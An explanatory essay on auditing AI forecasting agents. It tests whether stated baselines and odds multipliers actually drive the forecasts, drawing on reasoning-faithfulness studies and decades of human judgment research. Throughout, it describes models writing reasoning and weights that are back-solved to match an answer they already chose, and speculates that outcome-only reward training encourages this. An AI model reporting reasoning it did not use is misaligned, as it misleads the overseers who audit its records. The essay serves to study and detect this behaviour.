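A reasoning trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs the trace to find that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could decode the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. On hard, multi-step science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Moments such as backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change of belief, so they were probably genuine.

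This suggests trusting a computed baseline more than the multipliers in a forecast record, because the multipliers are more likely to be back-solved. A model can't easily know that Apple's share price has a 23.6% chance of rising 1.1% without doing the calculation. But it can instantly produce a multiplier of 0.85 for weak futures, and 0.75 or 0.95 would look just as reasonable. A baseline that the model estimates from general knowledge leaves it as much freedom as a multiplier does.

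### Editing a structured record

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested models that fill in a structured record before answering. In one task, a model marks each item in a chemistry rubric true or false, then adds up the points to get a grade. The researchers flipped some entries, returned the edited rubric to the model and asked for the grade again. The rubric determines the grade exactly, so every edit has one correct result.

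They tested 12 models on four such tasks. The table shows how often, on average, the answer followed from the record before the edit, and how often it did so both before and after the edit. I calculated the averages from the results for each model.

| Task | Before the edit | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims with sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
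| Tracing a computer program | 46% | 23% |
| Checking claims against a table | 29% | 22% |

The drop was largest where the model could answer without using the record. The biggest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace of a computer program 74% of the time but passed both tests only 16% of the time. It could see the original program, so it could work out the output without the edited trace. On the chemistry task, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell only from 70% to 64%.

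Models were generally less likely to follow an edit that fixed an incorrect record than one that put a mistake into a correct record. This is a problem for people who plan to correct a forecaster's records by hand. Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised its score on the chemistry task from 52% to 63%, but lowered it on the first claim-checking task from 31% to 21%.

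The drop almost disappeared when the model passed the record to a tool that computed the answer, except in a few of the smallest models. This supports letting code do the multiplication, but the tool also made the test much easier, because the model only had to copy the edited record. The experiment used open models, with reasoning mode turned off in the Qwen models, so current reasoning models may do better.

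### Replacing the baseline

The rubric experiment fixes every part of the record and tests only the last step. To detect back-solving, a tester has to change one part and let the model choose the others again. In the Apple record, AuditForecast's baseline was 0.24, the product of its three multipliers was 0.74, and its forecast was 0.19. A tester could replace the baseline with 0.40, delete the multipliers and the forecast, and ask the model for new multipliers based on the same evidence.

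If the multipliers reflect the strength of the evidence, their product should stay near 0.74, and the forecast should rise to about 0.33. If the product falls to about 0.35, the forecast will still be 0.19, which indicates that the model is adjusting the multipliers to reproduce its first forecast.

| Product of new multipliers | New forecast | Share of the baseline change that reaches the forecast |
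|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 33% | all |
| 0.50 | 25% | about half |
| 0.35 | 19% | none |

The last column measures both changes in log odds. With several replacement baselines, a tester can plot the forecast's log odds against the baseline's, as Jhang did with base rates. A slope of 1 means that the forecast changes as much as the baseline, and a slope of 0 means that the multipliers cancel the change in the baseline.

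The replacement has to be believable. For Apple, the tester could change the overnight share price from $296.71 to $298.84 and leave everything else unchanged, which gives a baseline of 0.40. But a model that can search may find the real price. The new price is also above the previous day's close, which fits badly with the evidence that futures had fallen.

The hospital bill is a clearer case. The tester changes the count from 30 of 150 bills to 60 of 150, which raises the base rate from 20% to 40%. With the odds multiplier of 2 for the committee chair's support, the forecast should rise from 33% to 57%. To keep it at 33%, the model would have to change the multiplier to 0.75, as if the chair's support made the bill less likely to pass. A model is unlikely to do that, but it might keep the forecast down by adding adjustments for the crowded calendar and the lobbying. The tester should therefore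 let the model add and drop adjustments, as it could in normal use.

Multipliers can also change for good reasons. If the new baseline already includes some of the evidence, the model should move the multipliers for that evidence closer to 1. A model may also discount the claim that 60 of the 150 bills passed. The tester can keep the description of the reference class the same, turn off search, and give the model a separate field for objections to the baseline, where a reader will see them.

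### Controls

The most important control is to repeat the original request, because the multipliers vary from run to run. The tester should ask for them several times with the baseline of 0.24 and several times with 0.40. Suppose the natural logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. Ten runs with each baseline would easily be enough to distinguish a product of 0.74 from one of 0.35, since their logarithms differ by about four standard errors. Detecting a shift in the logarithm one fifth as large, at two standard errors, would take 57 runs with each baseline. It is better to spread those runs over many questions, since any one question may be unusual.

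A second control changes the wording but keeps the value. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares an unedited task with two edited versions, one that changes an intermediate value and one that preserves the meaning. For a forecast record, the tester could write "24 in 100" in place of 0.24. If that moves the multipliers as much as a new baseline does, the model is reacting to the edit itself rather than to the value. The tester should also decide beforehand how to treat missing or unreadable answers, because in the same study, counting them as failures made the models look less faithful than leaving them out did.

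A third control hides the baseline's value from the model. The model still sees how the forecaster calculated the baseline, which it needs to avoid double counting, but without the value it can't choose multipliers to reach a particular final number. If the multipliers' product is 0.74 when the baseline is hidden and 0.50 when the model sees a baseline of 0.40, seeing the baseline changed the multipliers.

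The order of the questions can also matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a starting probability, the likelihood of the evidence and an updated probability, with the likelihood question either first or last. A tester could likewise ask for the multipliers before the forecast in half the runs and after it in the rest.

Whether the original forecast is in the model's context also matters. In the same conversation, the tester can tell the model that its baseline contained an error and check whether it adjusts the multipliers to keep the forecast it already gave. A new conversation contains no earlier forecast, so multipliers that cancel the change in the baseline would suggest that the model forms its estimate from the evidence each time.

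I found no published study that has run this check on forecast records. The rubric experiment is the closest in method, but its models had no multipliers to choose. The models Jhang tested responded well to changes in the base rate, but his problems stated the accuracy of the test. This fixed the likelihood ratio, so the models could not work backward from an answer to choose one.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) took a model that makes recommendations and inserted a pattern of activations representing a particular belief. The recommendations changed to match that belief. A random pattern had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result. The task didn't involve forecasting, but the same method could show whether a forecasting model's answer depends on its internal baseline, even when it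 doesn't depend on the written one.

### Forecasters trained only on the final score

Rewarding a forecaster only for accurate final answers and probabilities might make back-solving more common, but I found no study that tests this directly. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was trained in roughly this way, but Sarfati and colleagues don't compare the faithfulness of its reasoning with that of Qwen3-8B, the model it came from. We therefore can't tell from their 23% figure whether the training made its reasoning more or less faithful.

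The indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. In Li and colleagues' study, the reasoning models trained with rewards for correct answers produced the cleanest traces and showed the largest signs of hidden knowledge. These models may have memorized more, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic problems and corrupted the middle step in some of the examples. When the corrupted share was small, the models learned to rely on the middle step. Above a threshold, they still wrote the step but learned to calculate the answer from the original problem. A forecaster trained on records with careless multipliers might likewise learn to state multipliers without using them to calculate its final number, though three-layer models that only do arithmetic are weak evidence for this.

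Somov and colleagues found that training aimed at faithfulness can raise accuracy without raising faithfulness. They trained Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed an edited record. On the chemistry task, the share of cases that passed both tests rose from 52% to 73%. On the first claim-checking task, accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share that passed both tests fell from 31% to 29%.

Eternis or anyone else with both models could run the baseline replacement test on Qwen3-8B and Eternis-Forecaster 8B, using the same questions and articles. If changing the baseline moved the forecast less after training, that would be the first direct evidence that rewarding the final score encourages back-solving.

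## How accurately people and models report the weights they use

AuditForecast multiplied Seattle's odds by 1.6 because of George Kirby's pitching. An auditor can test whether the pitching affected the forecast that much in a single game by replacing the baseline or deleting an article. The auditor can also test whether the forecaster generally gives pitching that much weight, by measuring how much good pitching moves its probabilities over many games. Psychologists have run this kind of check on people since about 1960.

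### Fitting weights to a set of forecasts

The auditor first asks the forecaster how much each fact usually counts. In separate conversations, the forecaster then gives probabilities for many games with different facts. A regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing those probabilities:

ln(forecast odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(baseline odds) + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + error

Each *x* is a fact, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each *w* is that fact's fitted weight. Raising *e* to the power *w* gives a fitted odds multiplier, which the auditor can compare with the stated one. If the forecaster takes full account of the baseline, *b* will be close to 1.

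Suppose a model forecasts four invented games between equally good teams, so the baseline is 50% and its log odds are zero.

| Pitching advantage like Kirby's | Venue | Forecast | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Away | 47% | −0.12 |
| No | Home | 53% | 0.12 |
| Yes | Away | 53% | 0.12 |
| Yes | Home | 58% | 0.32 |

The log odds average 0.22 with the pitching advantage and 0 without it, so the fitted weight is 0.22, which is a multiplier of 1.25. If the model had reported a multiplier of 1.6 for this advantage, its reported weight would be 0.47 in log odds, more than twice the fitted weight. Moving from away to home also adds 0.22. Half of that, 0.11, is the penalty for playing away rather than on neutral ground. This penalty is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.90, the same one AuditForecast's agent used.

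The model has to produce these probabilities itself, because if code calculates them by multiplying the stated multipliers, a regression on them will only return those multipliers.

Four games are too few in practice. If the model's log odds vary at random by 0.4 from game to game, a test with the pitching advantage in 50 of 100 games would put the multiplier between about 1.07 and 1.46, which is enough to reject 1.6.

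Real games also make the weights harder to estimate, because good pitchers often play for good teams. When two facts have a correlation of 0.78, the margin of error on each weight is 1.6 times as large as when they are uncorrelated. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, describe an experiment by Schmitt with correlations that high. Participants predicted students' grades from up to four measures, each of which correlated at 0.42 to 0.53 with the grades. Yet the best-fitting weights were 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40, so anyone who gave the second measure a positive weight would have looked badly mistaken. Invented cases avoid this problem because the auditor can vary each fact independently.

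### What people say about their own weights

Most of the early studies asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers to rate shares. Participants then said how heavily they had relied on each score or indicator, often by dividing 100 points among them. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971). They concluded that people had poor insight into their own weights, and that every study that allowed a comparison had found serious discrepancies between the weights people reported and those inferred from their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson called this a fair assessment, but they were struck that almost all the studies had also found some agreement.

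In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) compared how stockbrokers and students judged shares described by eight yes-or-no facts. The average stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students were more aware of how they did the task because they had learned it recently, while the brokers judged more or less automatically. That is plausible, but each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of weights, so chance could easily produce the gap. The paper presents the experiment as an illustration of a method.

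John and Edwards argue that by 1978 the 1971 verdict was no longer justified, if it ever had been, partly because researchers had often compared stated weights with the wrong statistic. A weight can mean a slope (how far the judgment moves when the fact changes) or the share of the variation in judgments that the fact explains. If two unrelated facts vary equally and one has twice the slope, it explains four times as much variation. In an experiment by Brehmer and Qvarnström, people understood weights as slopes. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who rated shares on 11 factors. Their stated weights closely matched the sizes of the effects but not the variation explained. The logarithm of an odds multiplier is a slope, so an auditor should compare it with a slope.

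Stated weights also predict people's judgments fairly well. Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking for weights and got similar results. When people judged financial-aid applicants described by three facts, their stated weights explained 74% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 80% for weights fitted to those judgments and 62% for equal weights. For graduate-school applicants described by seven facts, the figures were 53%, 66% and 39%. People evidently know something about their weights, but less when there are more of them. Summers and colleagues found that participants reported using more facts than had a detectable effect on their judgments, so a long list of adjustments may include some that had no effect on the estimate.

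In most of these studies, nobody knew the correct weights in advance. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, dealt with this by teaching people a rule for pricing diamonds. In the first of two experiments, nine students saw 100 diamonds with ratings from 0 to 10, guessed each price and then saw the true one, which followed this formula apart from some random noise:

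price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500

The students then gave the least important attribute a weight of 10 and weighted the others in proportion. A perfect answer would be 10 for colour, 20 for clarity, 40 for cut and 80 for carat. Across both experiments, with 17 people, prices computed from the stated weights closely matched those from the true weights.

John and Edwards call this strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes, but they had asked the students what determines a diamond's worth, not how they had reached their guesses. Someone could learn what determines a diamond's worth without observing how they make their own guesses. Over the last 50 diamonds, values calculated from the students' stated weights had a median correlation of 0.70 with their guesses, compared with 0.80 for fitted weights. Three students' stated weights matched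 their guesses poorly.

### Nisbett and Wilson's objection

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can report their reasoning accurately without observing it. People asked why they enjoyed a party may think about why anyone enjoys parties and answer that they liked the guests. Similarly, a stockbroker can state sensible weights by remembering what textbooks recommend.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application for a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants gave the applicant four ratings and said how each fact had affected each one. Observers who had not read the application guessed what the effects would be.

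| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where common sense gives the right answer, and observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the case.

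The experiment is weaker evidence than these numbers imply. Each correlation covers only five facts. Each participant read only one application, so the "actual effects" are differences between groups, and no participant had a fitted weight of her own. If attractiveness raised one woman's liking for the applicant and lowered another's, both could have reported the effect on themselves correctly and still looked wrong against the average. Critics of the paper also objected that it never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that participants had some access to them.

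The comparison with outsiders is still useful, and it is easy to apply to AI. An auditor can describe the task to a second model, without showing it the forecasts, and ask how much a pitching advantage probably counts. If the second model's estimate is also 1.6, a correct answer from the forecaster shows only that it weighs pitchers in the usual way. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, and this works for models too.

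### Recalling weights and recognising them

*The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) belongs to a line of research in which participants try to pick out their own weights from several sets, which is easier than producing the numbers themselves. This research suggests that people can often recognise weights they would have described badly.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a person's fitted weights for four facts are 60, 25, 10 and 5, but the person states 40, 30, 20 and 10. The first stated weight is off by 20 points, which is a serious error. The person can still easily tell their fitted weights from a colleague's weights of 15, 20, 55 and 10, because knowing which fact matters most is enough. To state weights, people must also turn a vague sense of importance into points, and they tend to spread the points too evenly.

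Recognising one's own weights is therefore a less demanding test, and its difficulty depends on the alternatives. If everyone weighs the facts similarly, even a person with good insight may choose the wrong set of weights. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions by regression.

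Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, notes that self-insight studies compare two reconstructions of a person's judgment policy, one from statistics and one from the person's own description, and that an error in either can cause a mismatch. An auditor whose regression gives a weight of 1.25 where the forecaster stated 1.6 should therefore check the regression before concluding that the forecaster misreported the weight.

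### Models that report weights they were taught

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a version of the diamond experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each decision had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

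The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and a regression recovered the weights they were using:

log odds of choosing A over B = *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + constant

Here *d* is the difference between the two options on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models couldn't infer their weights from their earlier choices.

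| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not taught the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model taught the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody taught, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody taught, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

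The first row is a control, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study. The original models' reports barely matched the weights that the fine-tuned models used, so common sense can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. For the third row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

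The last two rows come from 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The training in self-report carried over to these decisions. But these weights weren't assigned at random, so a model may use its general knowledge of Jean Valjean both to choose his cereal and to guess the weights. Asking a different model to guess them would show how much of the 0.71 depends on self-knowledge.

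Even in the best results, a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation in the weights. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the fitted weights, which are estimated from a limited number of choices. A correlation also does not detect exaggeration. If a forecaster stated multipliers of 1.6 and 0.8 but acted on their square roots, 1.26 and 0.89, the correlation between the log multipliers would be perfect. To test a claim like "×1.6", an auditor also has to compare the sizes of the stated and fitted multipliers.

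Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because fine-tuning on the choices may have separately taught them to give matching descriptions. They also tested only two models, both from 2024, on choices between two options with five numerical attributes. An AI forecaster has to find its own facts, often in prose, and decide which matter, so its reports of the weights it uses could be much less accurate.

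### A general policy and a single forecast

A fitted weight is an average over many forecasts. A fitted multiplier of 1.25 for pitching could mean that the model used about 1.25 every time, or that it used 1.6 in half the games and 0.98 in the other half. In the second case, a record that states 1.6 for one game might be correct. Finding out which multiplier the model used in that game requires the removal and replacement tests described earlier.

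Weights often vary from case to case. Both of Slovic's stockbrokers let the effect of one factor depend substantially on the others. In an experiment by Birnbaum (1976), a piece of information moved people's predictions less when they had more information or when the other information was more reliable. A forecaster might reasonably do the same and give a starting pitcher less weight when the team's best hitters are known to be injured. The auditor can allow for this by adding a term such as *w*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, which measures how much the combined effect of the two facts differs from the sum of their separate effects. The auditor needs more forecasts to estimate each extra term.

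Regression is also useful when code computes the final number. The auditor can regress the logarithm of each record's combined multiplier on the facts listed in the record, then add a variable the record doesn't mention, such as the betting odds. If the combined multiplier rises when bookmakers favour a team more than the baseline does, even among games with similar pitchers and venues, the forecaster may be choosing multipliers to match the odds, or the forecaster and the bookmakers may both be responding to injury news that the record leaves out. The auditor can't tell which from the regression, but can use it to find the games with the largest unexplained multipliers and rerun those forecasts without the odds.

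*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that regressions fitted to human judges' predictions had forecast outcomes better than the judges themselves. One likely reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. A developer could test whether this also holds for an AI forecaster by saving the fitted regression's forecasts alongside the AI's own and scoring both against the outcomes.

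## Scoring the base rate and the adjustments after the outcome

Once a question resolves, an auditor can score a forecast record more than once. The baseline probability is a forecast in its own right, so the auditor can score it as if the forecaster had stopped there, then score the full forecast and see what the adjustments added. The three AuditForecast records examined earlier show the arithmetic:

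| Question | Outcome | Baseline | Brier score | Full forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple closes above $300 | No | 23.6% | 0.056 | 19% | 0.036 |
| Seattle beats St. Louis | Yes | 47% | 0.281 | 56% | 0.194 |
| Olivia Dean passes 206 million streams | Yes | 72% | 0.078 | 74% | 0.068 |

The adjustments helped in all three printed examples, but three are too few to show whether adjustments usually help. Cao and colleagues made the same comparison on 369 Polymarket questions about whether a quantity would pass a threshold. The baselines alone had a Brier score of 0.0980 and the full forecasts scored 0.0938, so the baselines accounted for most of the accuracy.

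Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but that is easy to beat when the current price makes one answer much more likely. Cao and colleagues also gave two time-series forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, a year of past data for each question. The models scored 0.1237 and 0.1241, respectively. AuditForecast's baselines scored 0.026 better than Chronos-2, about six times the improvement from the adjustments.

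The gain from the adjustments, 0.0042, would probably be about two standard errors if the questions were independent. Many stock prices move together, so the true uncertainty is larger. However, adjustments improved the score with all three language models on all three question sets that Cao and colleagues tried.

This comparison requires a baseline that was worked out, not a default. Cao and colleagues also tested a looser format, in which the agent listed evidence, weighted each item and chose how to combine them. The agent nearly always started from 50%, so an auditor would have no meaningful baseline to score.

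### A regression on the parts

Comparing two Brier scores can hide useful adjustments that are too large. A regression over many resolved questions can reveal them:

ln(odds of the outcome) = *a* + *b* × ln(baseline odds) + *c* × (ln LR₁ + … + ln LRₙ)

Here each LR is an odds multiplier from the record. A single outcome is only yes or no, so the auditor uses logistic regression, which finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If *a* is 0 and *b* and *c* are both 1, the equation is the same as the forecaster's own calculation, and no correction is needed. Otherwise:

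- *a* measures a general lean. If it is −0.3 and the other two are 1, the odds should be 26% lower on every question.
- *b* measures how far to trust the baselines. Below 1, they are too extreme. With a *b* of 0.8, a baseline of 5% should have been about 9%.
- *c* measures how far to trust the adjustments. Below 1, they are too large, at 0 they carry no information, and below 0 they point the wrong way. Above 1, they are too timid.

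Suppose a forecaster starts at a base rate of 20%, applies odds multipliers whose product is 4, and states 50%. The regression on its past forecasts gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. Halving the log of a multiplier is the same as taking the multiplier's square root, so the 4 becomes 2. The corrected odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of 33%.

If 33% is right, then over many such questions the baseline alone would average a Brier score of 0.240, the stated forecast 0.250 and the corrected forecast 0.222. A developer who compared only the baseline with the stated forecast would discard the adjustments, even though halving them would give the best score. More generally, the benefit of moving in the right direction and the harm of overshooting roughly cancel when *c* is near 0.5. If AuditForecast's small gain wasn't luck, it suggests that the adjustments should have been given somewhat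 more than half weight.

The *c* in this regression has the same function as the factor *k* that shrinks overlapping evidence. An auditor can also fit separate values for upward and downward adjustments, or for different kinds of evidence. The auditor should fit these values on older questions and test them on newer ones, because a good fit to the older questions doesn't show that the values will work on new ones.

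Values of *b* and *c* close to 1 don't rule out back-solving, since a model that copies an accurate market price will also produce them.

### How many questions this takes

Telling a *c* of 0.5 from a *c* of 1 takes more data than most developers have. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of resolved questions is roughly

*n* = 31.4 ÷ (*v* × *s*²)

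where *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the forecasts, and *s* is the standard deviation of the summed log multipliers. The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that the adjustments are unrelated to the baselines.

| Forecasts | *v* | Typical combined multiplier | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 28%, with large adjustments | 0.20 | 2 or ½ | 330 |
| Similar to AuditForecast's | 0.094 | 1.2 or 0.83 | 9,000 |
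| Around 1%, with large adjustments | 0.0099 | 2 or ½ | 6,600 |

The second row is an estimate. If AuditForecast's forecasts are well calibrated, their *v* should be close to their Brier score. For *s*, Cao and colleagues report an average combined adjustment of 0.153 in log odds, on a small group of events where the agent had merged related factors. If the adjustments are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.19. With those figures and 369 questions, the standard error of *c* would be about 0.9, too large to distinguish accurate adjustments from worthless ones.

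Random variation in the multipliers also lowers *c*. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 events, the log multipliers for the same factor had a standard deviation of 0.074, nearly half the average combined adjustment. This much noise could lower *c* to about 0.85 even if the multipliers were right on average. Averaging several runs before multiplying would reduce the noise.

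For questions about a quantity, an auditor can learn more by storing the quantity as well as the yes-or-no answer. The multipliers in the Apple forecast lowered the probability from 23.6% to 18.6%, which is equivalent to expecting a closing price about 0.26% lower. Across many stocks, the auditor can compare these implied shifts with the actual price changes. Under AuditForecast's normal model, the closing price carries about twice as much information about the shift as the yes-or-no answer when the threshold is as near as Apple's, and nearly eight times as much when it is two standard deviations away.

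### What AuditForecast's own audit found

Cao and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices. Of the baselines, 91.8% used the same kind of model, with volatility figures from different sources. The baselines alone scored better than market prices on the same questions, whether the volatility came from option prices, recent price movements or a mixture of the two. This is reassuring about the method, but we can't rank the sources from these results because each one covers a different set of questions.

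To score the adjustments, a language model with web search was given the record and the outcome, reconstructed what had happened between the forecast and the deadline, and graded each multiplier. It rated the direction correct for 73% of the adjustments and the size reasonable for 66%. Overstated adjustments were much more common than understated ones. The model also listed price drivers that the agent could have known about, and judged that the agent had accounted for 74% of them. The agent tended to miss those that required combining several sources, such as a whole industry's shares moving together.

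The weakness of this method is that one outcome can't show that a multiplier was wrong. The hospital bill's multiplier of 2 for the committee chair's support came from counts in which 24 of the 36 bills that a chair co-sponsored failed. A judge who reviewed those failures one at a time would find that the chair's support had achieved nothing and might mark the multiplier as overstated in every case, even though 2 is exactly right for the group.

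Hindsight also makes it easy to find a cause for whatever happened. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, retell Nassim Taleb's story about the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US Treasury bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both moves to the capture. A model that searches the news after a share has fallen will find articles explaining the fall, and an adjustment that mentions the same events will look correct.

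The judge could answer "ambiguous" on direction and "hard to judge" on size, which helps if it uses those options often enough. A developer can test for hindsight bias by giving the judge the same record with a false outcome and a matching invented price history. If the judge reverses its verdicts on the multipliers, those verdicts mostly reflect the outcome. Testing the judge on simulated records with known likelihood ratios would show how often it marks a correct multiplier as wrong.

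A model judge is more reliable when its task doesn't depend on the outcome. Cao and colleagues asked two stronger models to look for double counting, where adjustments share an underlying cause. GPT-5.6 found it at a rate of 12.7% when the agent skipped its independence check and 5.8% when it made the check. Claude Opus 4.8 found rates of 12.7% and 8.7%.

Outcomes support the same conclusion. On the events where the check had merged related factors, skipping it raised the average number of adjustments from 1.12 to 2.62 and the average combined adjustment from 0.153 to 0.244 in log odds. The Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Together, the extra adjustments made these forecasts less accurate, which is stronger evidence of overstatement than judging any single adjustment by its outcome.

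### Adjustments in business forecasting

Companies have kept both numbers for decades. Software forecasts how many units of each product will sell, usually by extrapolating past sales, and planners then adjust the figure for a promotion, a price change or the weather. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

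*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of that study, includes a regression much like the one for forecast records. It predicts sales from the software's forecast and the planner's adjustment, each with its own weight. If the planners' forecasts had been as good as possible, both weights would have been 1. The weights on the software's forecast were close to 1, between 0.86 and 1.00. The table gives the weights on the adjustments and the average percentage errors on later sales not used to fit the weights.

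| Adjustments | Weight | Software's error | Planners' error | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.45 | 32% | 43% | 33% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.99 | 53% | 30% | 29% |
| Retailer, upward | 0.27 | 30% | 48% | 27% |
| Retailer, downward | 0.62 | 35% | 24% | 19% |

If the software predicts 1,000 units and a manufacturer's planner raises that to 1,200, the weights imply a forecast of about 1,077. But if the planner lowers the 1,000 to 800, the forecast should stay very close to 800. When the researchers applied one correction to both directions by halving every adjustment, the manufacturers' error on downward adjustments rose from 30% to 49%. An auditor of AI forecasts should therefore check whether adjustments toward "yes" and toward "no" need different values of *c*.

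At the manufacturers, the smaller half of the upward adjustments went in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. Yet cancelling the smaller half of all adjustments didn't improve accuracy, because most of the lost accuracy came from the big mistakes. The main reason to drop small adjustments is to save the planners' time.

A low weight can mean that the forecaster was estimating something other than the outcome being scored. When the retailer's planners adjusted forecasts upward, they more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin learned from talking to them that they were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, which is higher than the most likely demand. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes experiments in which people allowed for stock targets even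 when they were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. A low *c* for an AI forecaster could have a similar cause. If the forecaster counts a bill as passed when legislators fold the text into the budget, but the resolution rule doesn't, the forecaster's evidence about budget talks will look worthless.

Percentage errors can also mislead. Dividing an error by actual sales makes it look larger when sales are low, and sales are often low when an upward adjustment has overshot. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that upward adjustments at one company left the average percentage error unchanged at 26%. When they compared errors in units product by product, the same adjustments reduced error by about 12%, and downward adjustments reduced it by about 20%. So percentage errors exaggerate the case against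 upward adjustments, though downward adjustments still helped more. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, conclude that many common measures are unsuitable for this kind of data. The Brier score avoids this distortion because it doesn't divide by the outcome.

At a second company, Davydenko and colleagues used past errors to correct new forecasts. A straight-line fit gave the adjustments roughly half weight, and their more flexible corrections removed about a tenth of the remaining error on later sales. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) describes work by Brau and colleagues in which forecasts also improved when an algorithm estimated and corrected the bias in people's adjustments, both in the laboratory and in most of their field data.

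The largest recent analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It found less support for planners' adjustments, which typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did well. There was little sign that planners made good use of information the software lacked, which is supposed to be the reason for adjusting. Adjustments can also be judged by their effect on profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the inputs to an ordering system raised profitability by an average of 4.92%.

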